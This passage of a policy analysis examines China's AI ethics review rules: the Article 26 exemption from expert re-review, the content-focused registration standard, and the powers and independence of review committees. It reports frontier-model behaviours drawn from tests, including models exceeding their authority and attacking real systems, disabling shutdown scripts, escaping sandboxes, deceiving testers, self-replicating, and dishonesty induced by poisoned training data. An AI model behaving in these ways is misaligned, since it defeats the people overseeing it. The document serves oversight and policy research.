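In the Chinese text of the 2023 Measures, the item names two abilities: mobilising public opinion and society, and guiding social consciousness. It joins them with "和" ("and"), so a strict reader could require a system to have both. Geopolitechs' translation of the 2026 list also uses "and". Neither set of Measures defines the abilities. A general chatbot that explains news, history and politics to millions of people plausibly has both, but a model that only designs proteins has neither.

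The item has no condition about the scenario in which people will use the system. A laboratory that describes its model's purpose as "general assistance" may stay outside the autonomy item, but that description would not keep it outside this one.

The registration rules use a very similar test. Han Kun, in an April 2026 overview of Chinese AI regulation, explains that a generative AI service needs a security assessment and registration if it has "舆论属性或社会动员能力" (public-opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation). Either is enough, so a public chatbot that falls under the re-review item will almost always have to be registered too. The exemption could then remove most of the systems that would otherwise go to outside experts under that item.

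### The conditions in Article 26

Article 26 of MIIT's 2025 draft was titled "Coordination with Other Regulatory Measures", which suggests that the drafters wanted to spare companies from being checked twice for the same thing. The exemption depends on two conditions.

To be exempt, an activity must be subject to registration, filing, administrative approval or a similar measure. Article 26 lists deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services as examples of regulated areas. A public chatbot is clearly a generative AI service, but it is uncertain whether the exemption applies before registration is complete. Han Kun describes the exemption as applying to activities that have already completed registration, whereas in Geopolitechs' translation they need only be "subject to" it.

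The difference matters because expert re-review comes before development, while a company registers a service when it has something to offer the public. On Han Kun's reading, a company starting work on a new model could not yet use the exemption, which would mainly help with later versions of a registered service. On the looser reading, the company could skip expert re-review at the start because it would register its chatbot later. No outside expert would then have to see the project during training or internal testing.

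Compliance with ethical requirements must also be a condition of approval or part of what the other regulator supervises. This is easier to show for recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, since Zhong Lun's guide lists the rules on both among those that require ethics review. The evidence is weaker for generative AI. Geopolitechs' commentary claims that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file algorithms, but no article in its translation of the Measures imposes this duty. Regulators will probably still accept generative AI registration as meeting the condition, because Article 26 names these services and there would be little reason to name them if they never qualified.

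Neither condition requires the other regulator to examine the risk that concerns a reviewer. A registration process that checked a chatbot for discrimination and privacy violations could satisfy Article 26 even if no one assessed weapons risks.

If both conditions are met, expert re-review "may" be omitted. The Measures do not specify who decides this. The developer has to apply for expert re-review, so a company that considers itself exempt can choose not to apply. The word "may" probably lets the authority insist on a panel, but the authority would first have to know about the project.

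Article 26 waives only the expert panel. The company's ethics committee or a service centre must still do the first review. The project also stays on the re-review list, so the shorter six-month follow-up interval should still apply, and the company should still enter the project on the national ethics platform. Officials could use these entries to identify listed projects that never went to a panel.

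The rules are less clear about what happens when a registered chatbot acquires a dangerous ability. Listed projects normally repeat both reviews after a significant change in risk. But the exemption in Article 26 does not exclude such changes, so a company could argue that it needs to repeat only the first review.

The exemption is older than the 2026 Measures. Article 34 of the 2023 Measures already let projects skip expert re-review if they were subject to "administrative approval and other regulatory measures". It required the approving and supervising departments, as well as the organisation doing the work, to carry out their ethical responsibilities strictly and control the risks. The 2026 text adds registration and filing to the measures that qualify and leaves out this duty. The duty may still apply, because the 2023 Measures govern anything the 2026 Measures do not cover. If so, an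 official could use it to argue that the CAC should consider more serious ethical risks during registration, although the CAC did not sign the 2023 Measures.

### What registration tests

The current test is in State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its introduction gives registration as one of its uses. An appendix lists 31 risks in training data and generated content:

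- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subversion, promotion of terrorism, pornography and harmful false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property and disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and health;
- two risks for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information and automatic control: inaccurate content and unreliable content.

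None of the 31 items mentions loss of control, cyberattacks, or nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Some could cover part of misuse. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count as content prohibited by law or as endangering someone's health. No item covers an agent that disables its shutdown script, because the list concerns the content of data and answers, and the agent's answers might all be acceptable.

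The standard's second appendix sets out how to test a service. These are its main numerical checks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Generated content, by hand | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
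| Generated content, with software | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A chatbot can pass the test of generated content with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. The questions come from a bank of at least 2,000, of which only 20 must concern danger to people's health. If the bank met only these minimums, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten such questions, and the chatbot could give harmful answers to all ten and still pass.

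An average of this kind is a reasonable measure for insults or copied text, where each bad answer does limited harm, but a poor one for catastrophic misuse, where a single accurate answer about a pathogen could outweigh thousands of harmless ones. The separate refusal test is stricter, but its questions have to cover only the items on core values and discrimination. The standard also requires a model to answer any question that is not obviously extreme or obviously intended to produce illegal or harmful content. An attacker could therefore split a weapons project into ordinary chemistry questions that the model is supposed to answer.

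A few other requirements are more relevant to frontier safety. Providers must check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and keep the computers used for training separate from those that serve users. The separation's stated purpose is to prevent data leaks and improper access, and nobody has to test whether the model itself could get from one set of computers to the other. Providers must also have a procedure for repeating their own safety assessment after important updates. This is an advantage over the ethics rules, which do not specify when a new version of a model needs a new review. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete to release new models so quickly.

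The test has changed little in the respects that matter here. The October 2023 draft that Concordia AI described also had 31 items, with the same sample sizes and pass marks for manual checks. Frontier risks appeared briefly in between. In February 2024 TC260 issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document under which providers assess their own services and submit a report when they register. According to Kwan Yee Ng's 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, the document suggested that providers pay close attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication, self-modification and misuse for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons.

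Ng, who works at Concordia AI, pointed out that TC260 had set no concrete tests for these risks and that a May 2024 draft of the national standard did not specify them. She thought the newly released version 1.0 of the Framework might mean that standards bodies were taking the risks more seriously. But the final standard, issued in April 2025, did not restore the passage. Lack of expertise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the drafting organisations included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Fudan University. The named drafters also included Pan Xudong, very probably the Fudan researcher who signed the Shanghai dialogue statement three months later.

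Ng also argued that regulators could add such tests to the existing process. If they became worried about biological weapons, they could ask developers to assess this danger in the report they already submit at registration. That would be a fairly small change, though someone would still have to design the tests and judge the results.

### A public chatbot and an internal model

Suppose a company in Shenzhen trains a large general model and releases one version as a free chatbot for the Chinese public. It keeps a more capable version for its own engineers, who use it to write code and analyse experiments. Both versions can answer a wide range of biology questions and find flaws in software.

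The company's ethics committee reviews the chatbot before development begins. The chatbot is on the re-review list because of its influence on opinion, but the company relies on Article 26 and does not apply for expert re-review. The company then tests the chatbot against the 31 risks and registers it before launch. By launch, the only outsiders certain to have considered it are the committee's members from other organisations and the officials who handled the registration.

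The internal model also needs a first review, since developing it may pose ethical risks. Han Kun notes that the generative AI rules do not apply to a company that only develops a model or uses it internally without offering it to the public in China. The company therefore does not need to register the model as a generative AI service, and it cannot use this registration to claim the exemption.

If the internal model is on the re-review list, it must go to the experts, although the chatbot that millions of people use does not. Read literally, the public-opinion item puts the internal model on the list, because the item covers models as well as applications, and this model can write at least as persuasively as the chatbot. The company would reply, plausibly, that a model nobody outside can use cannot mobilise anyone, and the company's own committee decides whether to accept that argument.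 If the committee accepts it, and the model is not on the list for its autonomy either, the model faces neither expert re-review nor registration.

| | Public chatbot | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| First ethics review | Yes | Yes |
| On the list under the public-opinion item | Very probably | Disputed |
| Generative AI registration | Yes | No |
| Expert re-review | Probably not, if the company uses Article 26 | Yes if it is on the list, otherwise no |
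| Tests that the rules require | Content tests before launch | None specified |

The company might also describe both versions as a single project and claim that the chatbot's registration exempts all of it, although nobody has tested the internal version for registration. Article 26 refers to "activities" without explaining how to divide them. An authority could prevent this by limiting the exemption to the version the public will use.

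The case for expert re-review would be much stronger if a company published the internal model's weights without running a public service. The company would have no generative AI registration to rely on, and it would be harder to deny that a freely available model could influence opinion.

### Whether registration is a fair substitute

The exemption makes good sense for the risk that puts a chatbot on the list. The public-opinion item is about influence over society, and the largest group of tests in the registration standard concerns political and social content. A panel working from a project plan would struggle to learn as much about a chatbot's answers as an assessor who asks it 1,000 questions. Convening a panel for every large chatbot would also take companies and provinces time. Han Kun presents the exemption as a way to avoid repeating a review.

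The two checks overlap much less for frontier risks. A re-review panel with the right experts could ask if the developer had tested whether the model would help with weapons or try to avoid shutdown. A company can complete the content tests without having tested for either, so the exemption may replace a safety check with a content check.

Without a panel, the first review is the main place in the ethics process to raise catastrophic misuse. MIIT weakened that review in one respect between the 2025 draft and the final Measures. The draft required applicants to assess risks from "the intended use, misuse, and abuse" of the technology, but the final text refers only to its expected application.

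Article 26 doesn't limit the exemption to the public-opinion item, so it could also cover systems listed because of their autonomy. The substitution is hardest to defend for those systems. Suppose a company offers the public an AI agent that controls gas boilers in people's homes. The agent could be on the list because a mistake might kill someone, and it could also need registration as a generative AI service. The registration standard requires protective measures suited to the risk when a service is used for automatic control. But the only two risks it lists specifically for such services are inaccurate and unreliable content, and an agent could give accurate, useful answers about a boiler while ignoring the owner's instruction to turn it off.

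## What reviewers examine, and whether they could judge frontier risks

A company that skips the expert panel under Article 26 leaves frontier risks to the first review, where reviewers work mostly from documents the developer wrote. How much they learn depends on what those documents must contain and whether anyone on the committee can question them.

### The application file

The project plan's description of testing methods is the most valuable material that Article 12 of the 2026 Measures requires for reviewing a frontier model. If the plan includes no test for self-replication, the committee can object before the training run starts. But the plan has to describe only the methods, and the Measures set no deadline for submitting the results.

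Article 12 does not require a developer to state how much compute the training will use or how its previous model performed in dangerous-capability evaluations, both of which would help an assessor predict what the new model will be able to do. The developer also does not have to say who will have access to the weights or whether its engineers will use the model before release.

A committee can probably ask for these facts anyway. In Geopolitechs' translation, Article 12 lists what the materials "mainly include", which leaves room for other items, and Article 16 allows more than the usual 30 days when an applicant has to supply extra material. A company would find it hard to argue that a committee shouldn't ask for its previous model's test results, but the rules don't require the committee to ask.

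### Controllability

Of the six headings in Article 15, controllability is the closest to loss of control. Under it, reviewers check robustness, users' ability to intervene, and plans for monitoring and emergencies. *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, names controllability as one of only three headings when describing the focus of the review.

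Robustness here means coping with open environments, extreme situations and interference. Engineers usually call a system robust if it keeps working when conditions change. Rewarding this quality in an agent can be a mistake, because an agent that found another route whenever something blocked it would be robust but also harder to stop.

CAICT has seen such behaviour in its own tests. *AI越界警示* (2026), by Hu Naying, a deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, reports that models may widen the scope of their operations when something blocks their goal. Under particular test conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu adds that some evaluations in this field are run without the protections found in public products, so their results do not measure the risk of everyday use. A committee could still ask whether an agent stays within its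 limits when it cannot finish a task by permitted means.

The intervention criterion is whether users can control, guide and intervene in the system's basic operation. An off switch in the interface would satisfy a literal reading, even if the model could disable the script behind the switch. Hu points out that instructing a model not to access the internet or exceed its authority is no substitute for network isolation and access controls. Reviewers could ask which controls still work if the model ignores its instructions, and could ask to see an engineer stop an agent halfway through a task.

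Finally, reviewers check whether the developer has plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies, but not whether the plans work. Hu warns that an agent's abnormal actions can go unnoticed among many normal ones and may not show in its final answer, so a plan to read only the answers would miss many of them. Reviewers would want records of the commands the agent gave and the files it changed.

Some Chinese research could make emergency plans easier to test. AIR, a framework from Tianjin University, detects incidents while an agent is running, guides the agent through containment and recovery, and writes new rules to prevent similar failures. Concordia AI reports success rates above 90% for detection and repair. But AIR relies on the agent to carry out the recovery using its own tools, so it is better suited to mistakes such as deleting the wrong file than to cases where the agent is hiding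 what it did.

### The other criteria and the missing evidence

The table below pairs each of the six headings with the evidence a frontier safety assessor would probably want. The right-hand column is an inference, and the Measures require none of it.

| Heading | What reviewers check under Article 15 | Further evidence for frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value; a reasonable balance of risks and benefits | The worst plausible harm; a level of danger that no benefit can justify |
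| Fairness | Selection of training data; design of algorithms; measures against bias and exploitation | Checks for data that could teach dangerous skills or dishonesty |
| Controllability | Robustness; users' ability to intervene; monitoring and emergency plans | Tests for escape, self-replication and resistance to shutdown |
| Transparency | Disclosure of purpose, workings and risks; means of explaining the system | Full test reports, including failures; signs that the model recognised a test |
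| Accountability | Logs covering data, algorithms, models and systems; staff qualifications | Logs that the model cannot alter; a record of every internal copy |
| Privacy | Protection of private data | Security of the model's weights, which may depend on the same computers |

The biggest omission in the Measures is a threshold for dangerous capabilities, a level of skill in hacking or weapons design that would trigger stricter checks or rule a model out. Models that can influence public opinion do normally need expert re-review and more frequent follow-up. When assessing human well-being, the committee only weighs risks against benefits, so two committees could read the same test report on cyberattacks and reach opposite decisions while both applying Article 15 correctly.

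The Measures also do not mention deception or self-replication. A committee could raise both under controllability, since a model that misleads its testers or copies itself to other computers is difficult to control. But the committee would have to think of asking about these risks without prompting from the Measures, and then judge whether the developer's tests for them were adequate.

Models that a company uses only internally fall under the same criteria, because its engineers are users too. But the file reviewers examine centers on a product, its fields of application and its user groups. Xinhua reported in October 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute sees safety risks moving into the development stage and argues that a model can create risks during training, internal deployment and evaluation, even if the public never uses it.

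American and European developers have addressed timing more explicitly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an American organisation that tests AI models, reports that company policies usually include evaluations during training and before and after deployment. Under the Chinese rules, a committee would have to include that schedule in its approval.

### Thresholds that a committee could borrow

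A Chinese committee could use existing thresholds instead of inventing its own. In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is separate from TC260's document. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the framework as a detailed process for monitoring and managing risks from frontier systems, and calls Shanghai AI Lab a key state-backed laboratory.

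Their framework covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that runs without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. It uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early-warning indicator, and a red line marks an intolerable risk. Test results place a model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
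- In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.
- In the red zone, the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both.

The zones would fit a committee's powers quite well, since it could approve a project in the green zone with ordinary follow-up, attach conditions in the yellow zone, and suspend work in the red zone. They also resemble the early-warning thresholds and red lines that scientists requested in the international dialogues. But the framework is voluntary, and a committee that ignored it would not break the 2026 Measures.

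When researchers first tested models against these thresholds in 2025, every recent frontier model fell in the green or yellow zone and none crossed a red line. Researchers later used 17 more complex hacking scenarios and studied agents that expand their own memory and tools. They also found that contaminating 1–5% of a model's data could make it dishonest in unrelated subjects. This gives a committee a reason to ask about data quality for more than bias, because a developer could remove every discriminatory example and still leave enough bad data to make the model deceptive.

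Few companies seem likely to volunteer such results. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that no Chinese company that had signed the Seoul commitments, a set of international AI safety pledges, had fulfilled them.

### What the monitoring results show

Concordia AI has also built a platform that measures how risks change from one generation of models to the next. It gives models a risk index in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

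*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, in its 2025 baseline, the highest risk index of any model had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures describe the worst-scoring models, so they do not mean that loss of control became 50% more likely. The GPT and Claude models kept a low index in all four domains. For cyberattacks, the index of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then fell.

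Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported on 29 May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first-quarter results, while loss-of-control safety had stagnated.

One possible reason is that misuse safeguards are easier to train and test. A developer can show a model thousands of dangerous requests and reward it for refusing. But an agent might try to escape without receiving any dangerous request, because of how it chooses to complete a legitimate task. A committee should therefore not treat a high refusal score as evidence that a model is honest or easy to shut down.

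Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". Changes to the tests may explain part of the rise, so comparing the new indices with the 2025 percentages is risky. The threshold also may not be one of the red lines in Concordia AI's framework with Shanghai AI Lab. Still, a committee in late 2026 could not safely rely on the 2025 result that placed every model in the green or yellow zone.

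The 2025 percentages come from released models. A committee could use such results to compare the company's last model with its competitors, but not to predict what the next one will do or determine how a more capable internal version behaves.

Outside assessors also depend on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, assessed AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). Its reviewers noted that Z.ai had shared more about its risk assessment, but found that company disclosures in general gave too little attention to key risks. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey for the 2026 edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An ethics committee is better placed, because a developer must submit a file to obtain its approval.

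### Who could run the tests

CAICT is the most obvious official tester. It released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark on 10 February 2026, and AI Safety in China reports that the update added frontier risks. This addition partly reverses the narrowing Jeffrey Ding noticed in the early 2025 edition. CAICT has also invited companies to register for its first round of 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. An ethics committee could make approval conditional on taking part in these assessments.

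CnAISDA, the coalition that represents China abroad on AI safety, would be less help. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently, unlike the British and American institutes. According to AI Safety in China, a report by the World Internet Conference, an organisation close to the CAC, has proposed shared evaluation tools and testing platforms for cross-border early warning. If built, these platforms could eventually supply committees with tests.

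Hu's article gives the clearest Chinese account of what testers still lack. Hu writes that China has a foundation of safety assessments, standards and industry practice, but that methods still need work in three areas: tests during research and development, tests of high-risk autonomous abilities, and monitoring after deployment. A committee reviewing a frontier agent would need all three. Hu does not mention ethics review, but the admission is directly relevant because CAICT is one of the two institutes that plan to write the supporting standards.

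### The promised standards

CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) have announced standards that could fill some of these gaps. The risk assessment standard could specify which tests are required for "robustness", and the standard on reviewers' skills could require a committee to include someone who has run dangerous-capability evaluations.

Neither institute appears to have published any of these standards by the end of October 2026. According to 姜, MIIT said on 26 August that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards. That total covers AI as a whole, so it is a poor measure of progress on ethics review.

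The pilot programme that began in May should produce some standards. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) reports that the programme aims for more than five, along with a database of ethics risk cases and a set of technical tools. Xinhua adds that the organisers want to base technical standards on experience from actual reviews. This is a sensible way to write a procedure, but it could leave out frontier risks if the pilot committees mostly see cases of discrimination and emotional dependence.

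TC260 has moved faster, publishing an ethics and safety guideline for AI applications, TC260-005, on 19 May 2026. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026), the guideline covers issues including bias, unfair pricing, intellectual property and the protection of vulnerable groups. It is based on principles and creates no new rules. SESEC's summary mentions high-risk AI only for its effects on people's thinking and decisions.

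A 90-page TC260 report on agents is closer to what someone reviewing frontier AI needs. Concordia AI reports that the document maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. One of the eight would cover security testing and evaluation. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the report also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. An ethics committee could borrow these measures, although TC260 did not write them for ethics review.

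The delay matters because the Measures leave much of their detail to standards. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) expects the Measures to rely on standards in practice and predicts a rush of new ones on AI ethics. Until the standards on risk assessment and reviewers' skills appear, each committee has to decide for itself what counts as adequate evidence.

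### The reviewers' expertise

Members from different fields must attend a committee's meeting. The four required fields are AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Safety evaluation and cybersecurity are not among them, but the four fields are broad enough to include people with such experience.

An expert in AI technology who had spent twenty years on recommendation systems could read a description of a model's algorithms and notice a poor choice of training data, but might not know how to find an ability that the model conceals. A safety evaluator would ask whether the testers gave the model suitable tools, let it make several attempts and removed its safety training. Without these steps, the test may underestimate what the model can do.

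Judging weapons risks requires another kind of knowledge. A microbiologist can tell whether a model's answer would solve a difficult step in producing a pathogen, and a computer security specialist can tell whether attack code written by a model would work against a well-defended network. If these specialists only advise and cannot vote, the voting members have to understand the advice well enough to act on it.

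Service centres might be the easiest place to concentrate this expertise. They must employ full-time staff capable of carrying out ethics reviews, whereas a company's committee may meet only occasionally. A few centres with good evaluators could serve many laboratories. CAICT's proposed centre could combine reviews with the institute's own testing. But the Measures don't define "capable", so a centre staffed by lawyers and ethicists might qualify too.

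Xinhua reports that the pilot will compile training materials and offer regular ethics courses. This training will help with ordinary reviews, but a short course is unlikely to teach someone to detect a model that deliberately performs badly in tests.

Hiring qualified reviewers would not solve the whole problem for China, because specialists are still working out how to measure loss-of-control risk. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international list of research priorities, gives the assessment of this risk its own heading, alongside system evaluations and secure facilities for carrying them out. A well-qualified committee should therefore sometimes conclude that the evidence is too weak to support approval.

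### A review file for a frontier model

Suppose a company in Chengdu plans to train a general model for coding agents. Its engineers will use the model internally from June, and the company hopes to publish the weights in September. The file below would meet the legal criteria and also give a safety assessor useful information.

| When | What the company submits | Where it fits in the Measures |
|---|---|---|
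| Before training | Planned compute, data sources, security of the weights, and test results for the previous model | Project plan in Article 12 |
| Before training | Yellow and red lines for each serious risk, with the action the company will take at each | Risk assessment and prevention plan; balance of risks and benefits |
| During training and at the end | Tests for hacking, weapons knowledge, self-replication and AI research, with safeguards switched off | Testing methods; reports of changed risk |
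| Before internal use | Tests of escape, deception and shutdown; a list of the agents' permissions | Controllability and accountability |
| Before publishing the weights | Tests of how easily someone could remove the safeguards; an outside evaluator's report | Prevention plan; transparency |
| After release or internal deployment | Incident reports, and new tests after a major update or a change in tools or permissions | Monitoring plan and follow-up review |

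The company needs to test the model with safeguards off, to see what it can do, and with them on, to see how much of that ability an ordinary user could reach. The triggers in the last row follow Hu's advice to reassess a model after major updates, new tools or wider permissions.

In April, a test shows that the half-trained model can break into a simulated company network, which crosses the yellow line for cyberattacks. Under the plan the committee approved, the company pauses the run, moves the model to more isolated computers and brings in outside security specialists. The committee does not have to argue about whether the result is serious, because the company agreed to the line in January.

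In May, the company runs 200 escape tests in different isolated environments, and the model does not get out once. This sounds reassuring, but the committee should ask what 200 tests can prove. When an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, the highest probability consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/*n*:

3 ÷ 200 = 0.015, or 1.5% per attempt

If the company's agents carried out 10,000 similar tasks a day, an escape rate of 1.5% would mean 150 escapes a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 200 tests cannot show that. The calculation is also valid only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal work, and TC260 has described models that do not. The committee would therefore need evidence about the barriers outside the model, such as whether the computers have any physical connection to the internet.

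An outside evaluator should choose some of the tests without telling the developer in advance. Otherwise the developer could train the model, intentionally or not, to pass the tests in the file. The evaluator would also need access to the model itself, because nobody could tell from a written report whether a different prompt or tool would produce a worse result.

Some of the results would be dangerous to circulate, because a report showing exactly how the model helped with a pathogen could be almost as useful to an attacker as the model itself. The 2023 Measures already require reviews involving national security, state secrets or trade secrets to follow the relevant laws. The company could give the full biological results to a cleared specialist and give the other members a summary of the model's ability, how the testers measured it and how close it came to the red line.

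## Who can stop a project, and how closely it is watched afterwards

Test results like those in the Chengdu company's file protect people only if someone who reads them can stop the work. In China, the power to do so rests mainly with the developer's own ethics committee or the service centre it has hired. Outside experts can block a project on the re-review list before it starts, but they have no standing role after that. Government departments can punish violations, but neither set of Measures expressly allows them to halt an approved project because it has become dangerous.

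### The first decision

The committee or service centre must decide within 30 calendar days of accepting the application. It can extend this period if the case is complex or it is waiting for more material, as long as it states the new deadline. The Measures set no maximum extension.

A project needs approval from two-thirds of the committee members present. At a meeting with the minimum of five members, approval takes four votes, so any two members can block a project. The 2023 Measures require some members to come from other organisations but do not specify how many, so the company's employees could cast all four votes.

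An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same body. If the grounds are sufficient, that body makes a new decision within seven working days. The Measures give nobody else a right of appeal. An engineer who thought the committee had approved something dangerous could report a violation, but the committee may have judged poorly without committing one.

### Whether the experts' opinion binds the committee

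After a listed project passes the first review, the provincial authority or ministry convenes a panel of experts to review it and replies within 30 days of the application. The committee or service centre then makes the final decision. Article 32 of the 2023 Measures requires it to do so "based on" the experts' opinion, and Article 24 of the 2026 Measures uses nearly the same words. Neither article explicitly makes the opinion binding, so a committee might claim that it only had to consider it.

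Under the penalty provisions, a refusal by the experts is binding in effect. In AGORA's text, Article 47 of the 2023 Measures makes it a violation to carry out a listed activity "without having passed the S&T ethics review and expert reconsideration". The project must pass both, so if the committee approved it despite the experts' disapproval, the company would still break the rules by starting work.

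The expert panel's approval does not bind the committee, which could still turn the project down, for example because the panel had found a risk that the committee missed the first time. Neither set of Measures penalises a committee for being stricter than the experts.

The voting rule also favours caution at this stage. A panel has at least five experts in the field plus specialists in ethics and law, so the smallest would probably have seven people. Either decision needs two-thirds of the votes, which is five out of seven. If the panel split four to three in favour, it could issue neither an approval nor a disapproval. The Measures do not specify what happens next, but the project would not have passed.

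The panel can only approve or disapprove. Its members might be content for a company to train a model but want to see safety tests before it publishes the weights. They could recommend this, but the committee would have to make it a condition and enforce it.

### Stopping work after approval

Once work has begun, the committee or service centre may suspend or end it "when necessary". The Measures do not define this phrase or list any test result that would require a suspension.

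The 2023 Measures require a two-thirds majority for review decisions in general, so suspending a project probably requires one too. On a five-member committee, two dissenters can prevent a project from starting. If the same rule covers suspensions, stopping a project that is already running would take four votes, and two members who trusted the product team could keep it going.

When a project is suspended, the Measures also do not require the company to isolate the model's weights, withdraw its engineers' access or delete copies. In a drug trial, it may be enough to stop giving patients the drug, but an AI agent that has already obtained permissions on the company's computers could keep acting until someone removed them. A useful suspension order would therefore have to list these steps.

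The expert panel has no power to suspend a project. It reviews a listed project again only if a major change in risk sends the project through both reviews a second time. Provincial authorities and ministries supervise ethics review, investigate serious cases and punish violations. If an approved project became dangerous without anyone breaking a rule, officials would have to use a power from another law or persuade the committee to act. Few Chinese companies would be likely to ignore such a request from a ministry, but that influence comes from the ministry's general authority over industry.

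### How independent the reviewers are

The 2023 Measures require companies to give their internal ethics committees staff, offices and money, and to take effective steps to let them work independently. Members must withdraw from cases in which they have a conflict of interest. Obstructing a review is a violation, and authorities can punish members for favouritism or neglect of duty.

Neither set of Measures prevents an executive from chairing the committee or protects a member from dismissal after an unpopular vote. Members serve for up to five years and may serve again, so a member who wants another term has a reason to avoid such votes. Refusing a frontier training run might mean cancelling the company's most important product of the year.

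A committee of insiders can inspect the code and question the engineers, and it could meet on the day a test goes wrong. An outside body would usually learn of the problem later and understand the system less well. But these advantages depend on the committee's ability. Liu Junrong, head of a humanities and social sciences institute at Guangzhou Medical University, said in 张's *AI与伦理* (2026) that the ability of institutions' ethics committees varies widely. He also warned researchers against following the approved plan in form only. Liu was talking about medicine, where Chinese ethics committees have far more experience than they have with AI.

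Service centres are separate from the developer, but the developer chooses and commissions them, so a centre that often refused projects could lose customers. The final 2026 Measures bar one centre from doing both reviews of a project, which would let it check its own work. Concordia AI notes that the draft did not include this rule.

The rule does not prevent other conflicts of interest. It applies to each activity separately, so a centre could do the first review of a company's chatbot and the re-review of the same company's robot. Two centres could also regularly re-review each other's cases. Centres are allowed to sell both consulting and reviews, so one could help a company write its application and then review that application. The Measures do not forbid any of these arrangements, though supervisors could.

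A company refused by one centre might try another. The 2023 Measures discourage this a little by requiring applications to include information about previous ethics reviews of the activity. The list of application papers in the 2026 Measures does not mention previous reviews, though the 2023 requirement may still apply.

Expert re-review moves the decision further from the developer, but for most private companies it also involves a provincial government that may want the local AI industry to grow. In its notice *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), MIIT (工业和信息化部) invites provincial industry departments to nominate local projects for a national AI programme. Under the notice, departments should favour projects with strong innovation and good commercial prospects, and each can normally nominate up to 50. In April 2025, Guangdong's provincial leading group for AI and robotics published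 30 categories of AI use in manufacturing, education, healthcare and security, and asked departments to open them up faster.

The 2026 Measures let each provincial government choose the department responsible for AI ethics review. If a government chose its industry department, the same officials could nominate a company's model for a national programme and appoint the experts who decide whether the company may build it.

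This is evidence of a motive, but no published case shows a province putting pressure on a panel. Officials would also suffer if a local company caused a disaster. Experts must declare any direct interest in the project, and three of seven can withhold approval. But Article 29 of the 2023 Measures requires them to consider "the requirements of technology development" when judging whether the first review was reasonable, so a panel that wanted to be lenient could cite that article.

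Ministries have similar mixed duties. At a press conference on 26 August 2026, MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin promised support for advanced training chips, more investment in AI, and monitoring of AI safety risks, according to the Chengdu newspaper 成都商报. Central state-owned enterprises apply to ministries for expert re-review, so they may face officials with much the same interests.

### From application to first follow-up

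Suppose the Shanghai company submits its chemical-plant system for review in early 2027, and another company submits a coding agent that is not on the re-review list. Each company's committee accepts its application on 1 March and uses the full 30 days.

| Date | Chemical-plant system (listed) | Coding agent (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 March 2027 | Committee completes the first review | Committee approves the project, and work can begin |
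| 1 April | Company applies for expert re-review | |
| By 1 May | Provincial authority sends back the experts' opinion | |
| 6 May | Committee makes the final decision, and work can begin | |
| By 5 June | Company registers the project on the national platform | No registration of the individual project |
| By 6 November | First follow-up review | |
| By 31 March 2028 | Company has filed its yearly report on the project | First follow-up review |

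The 6 May date is an assumption, because neither set of Measures gives a deadline for the final decision. The two 30-day periods can also run longer, because the first review can be extended and, under the 2023 Measures, an authority "generally" replies within 30 days.

The follow-up intervals are also general upper limits of six months for listed projects and 12 months for others. A committee may set shorter intervals, and could require monthly reports while a model is in training. But a committee that knows little about frontier AI may use the maximum.

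At the first follow-up, reviewers check whether the project matches its approved plan, whether the company has put its safeguards in place and whether the risks may have changed. When two members do this under the simplified procedure, the case goes to a full meeting if either gives a negative opinion or has doubts, or if they disagree.

### How much a model could change between reviews

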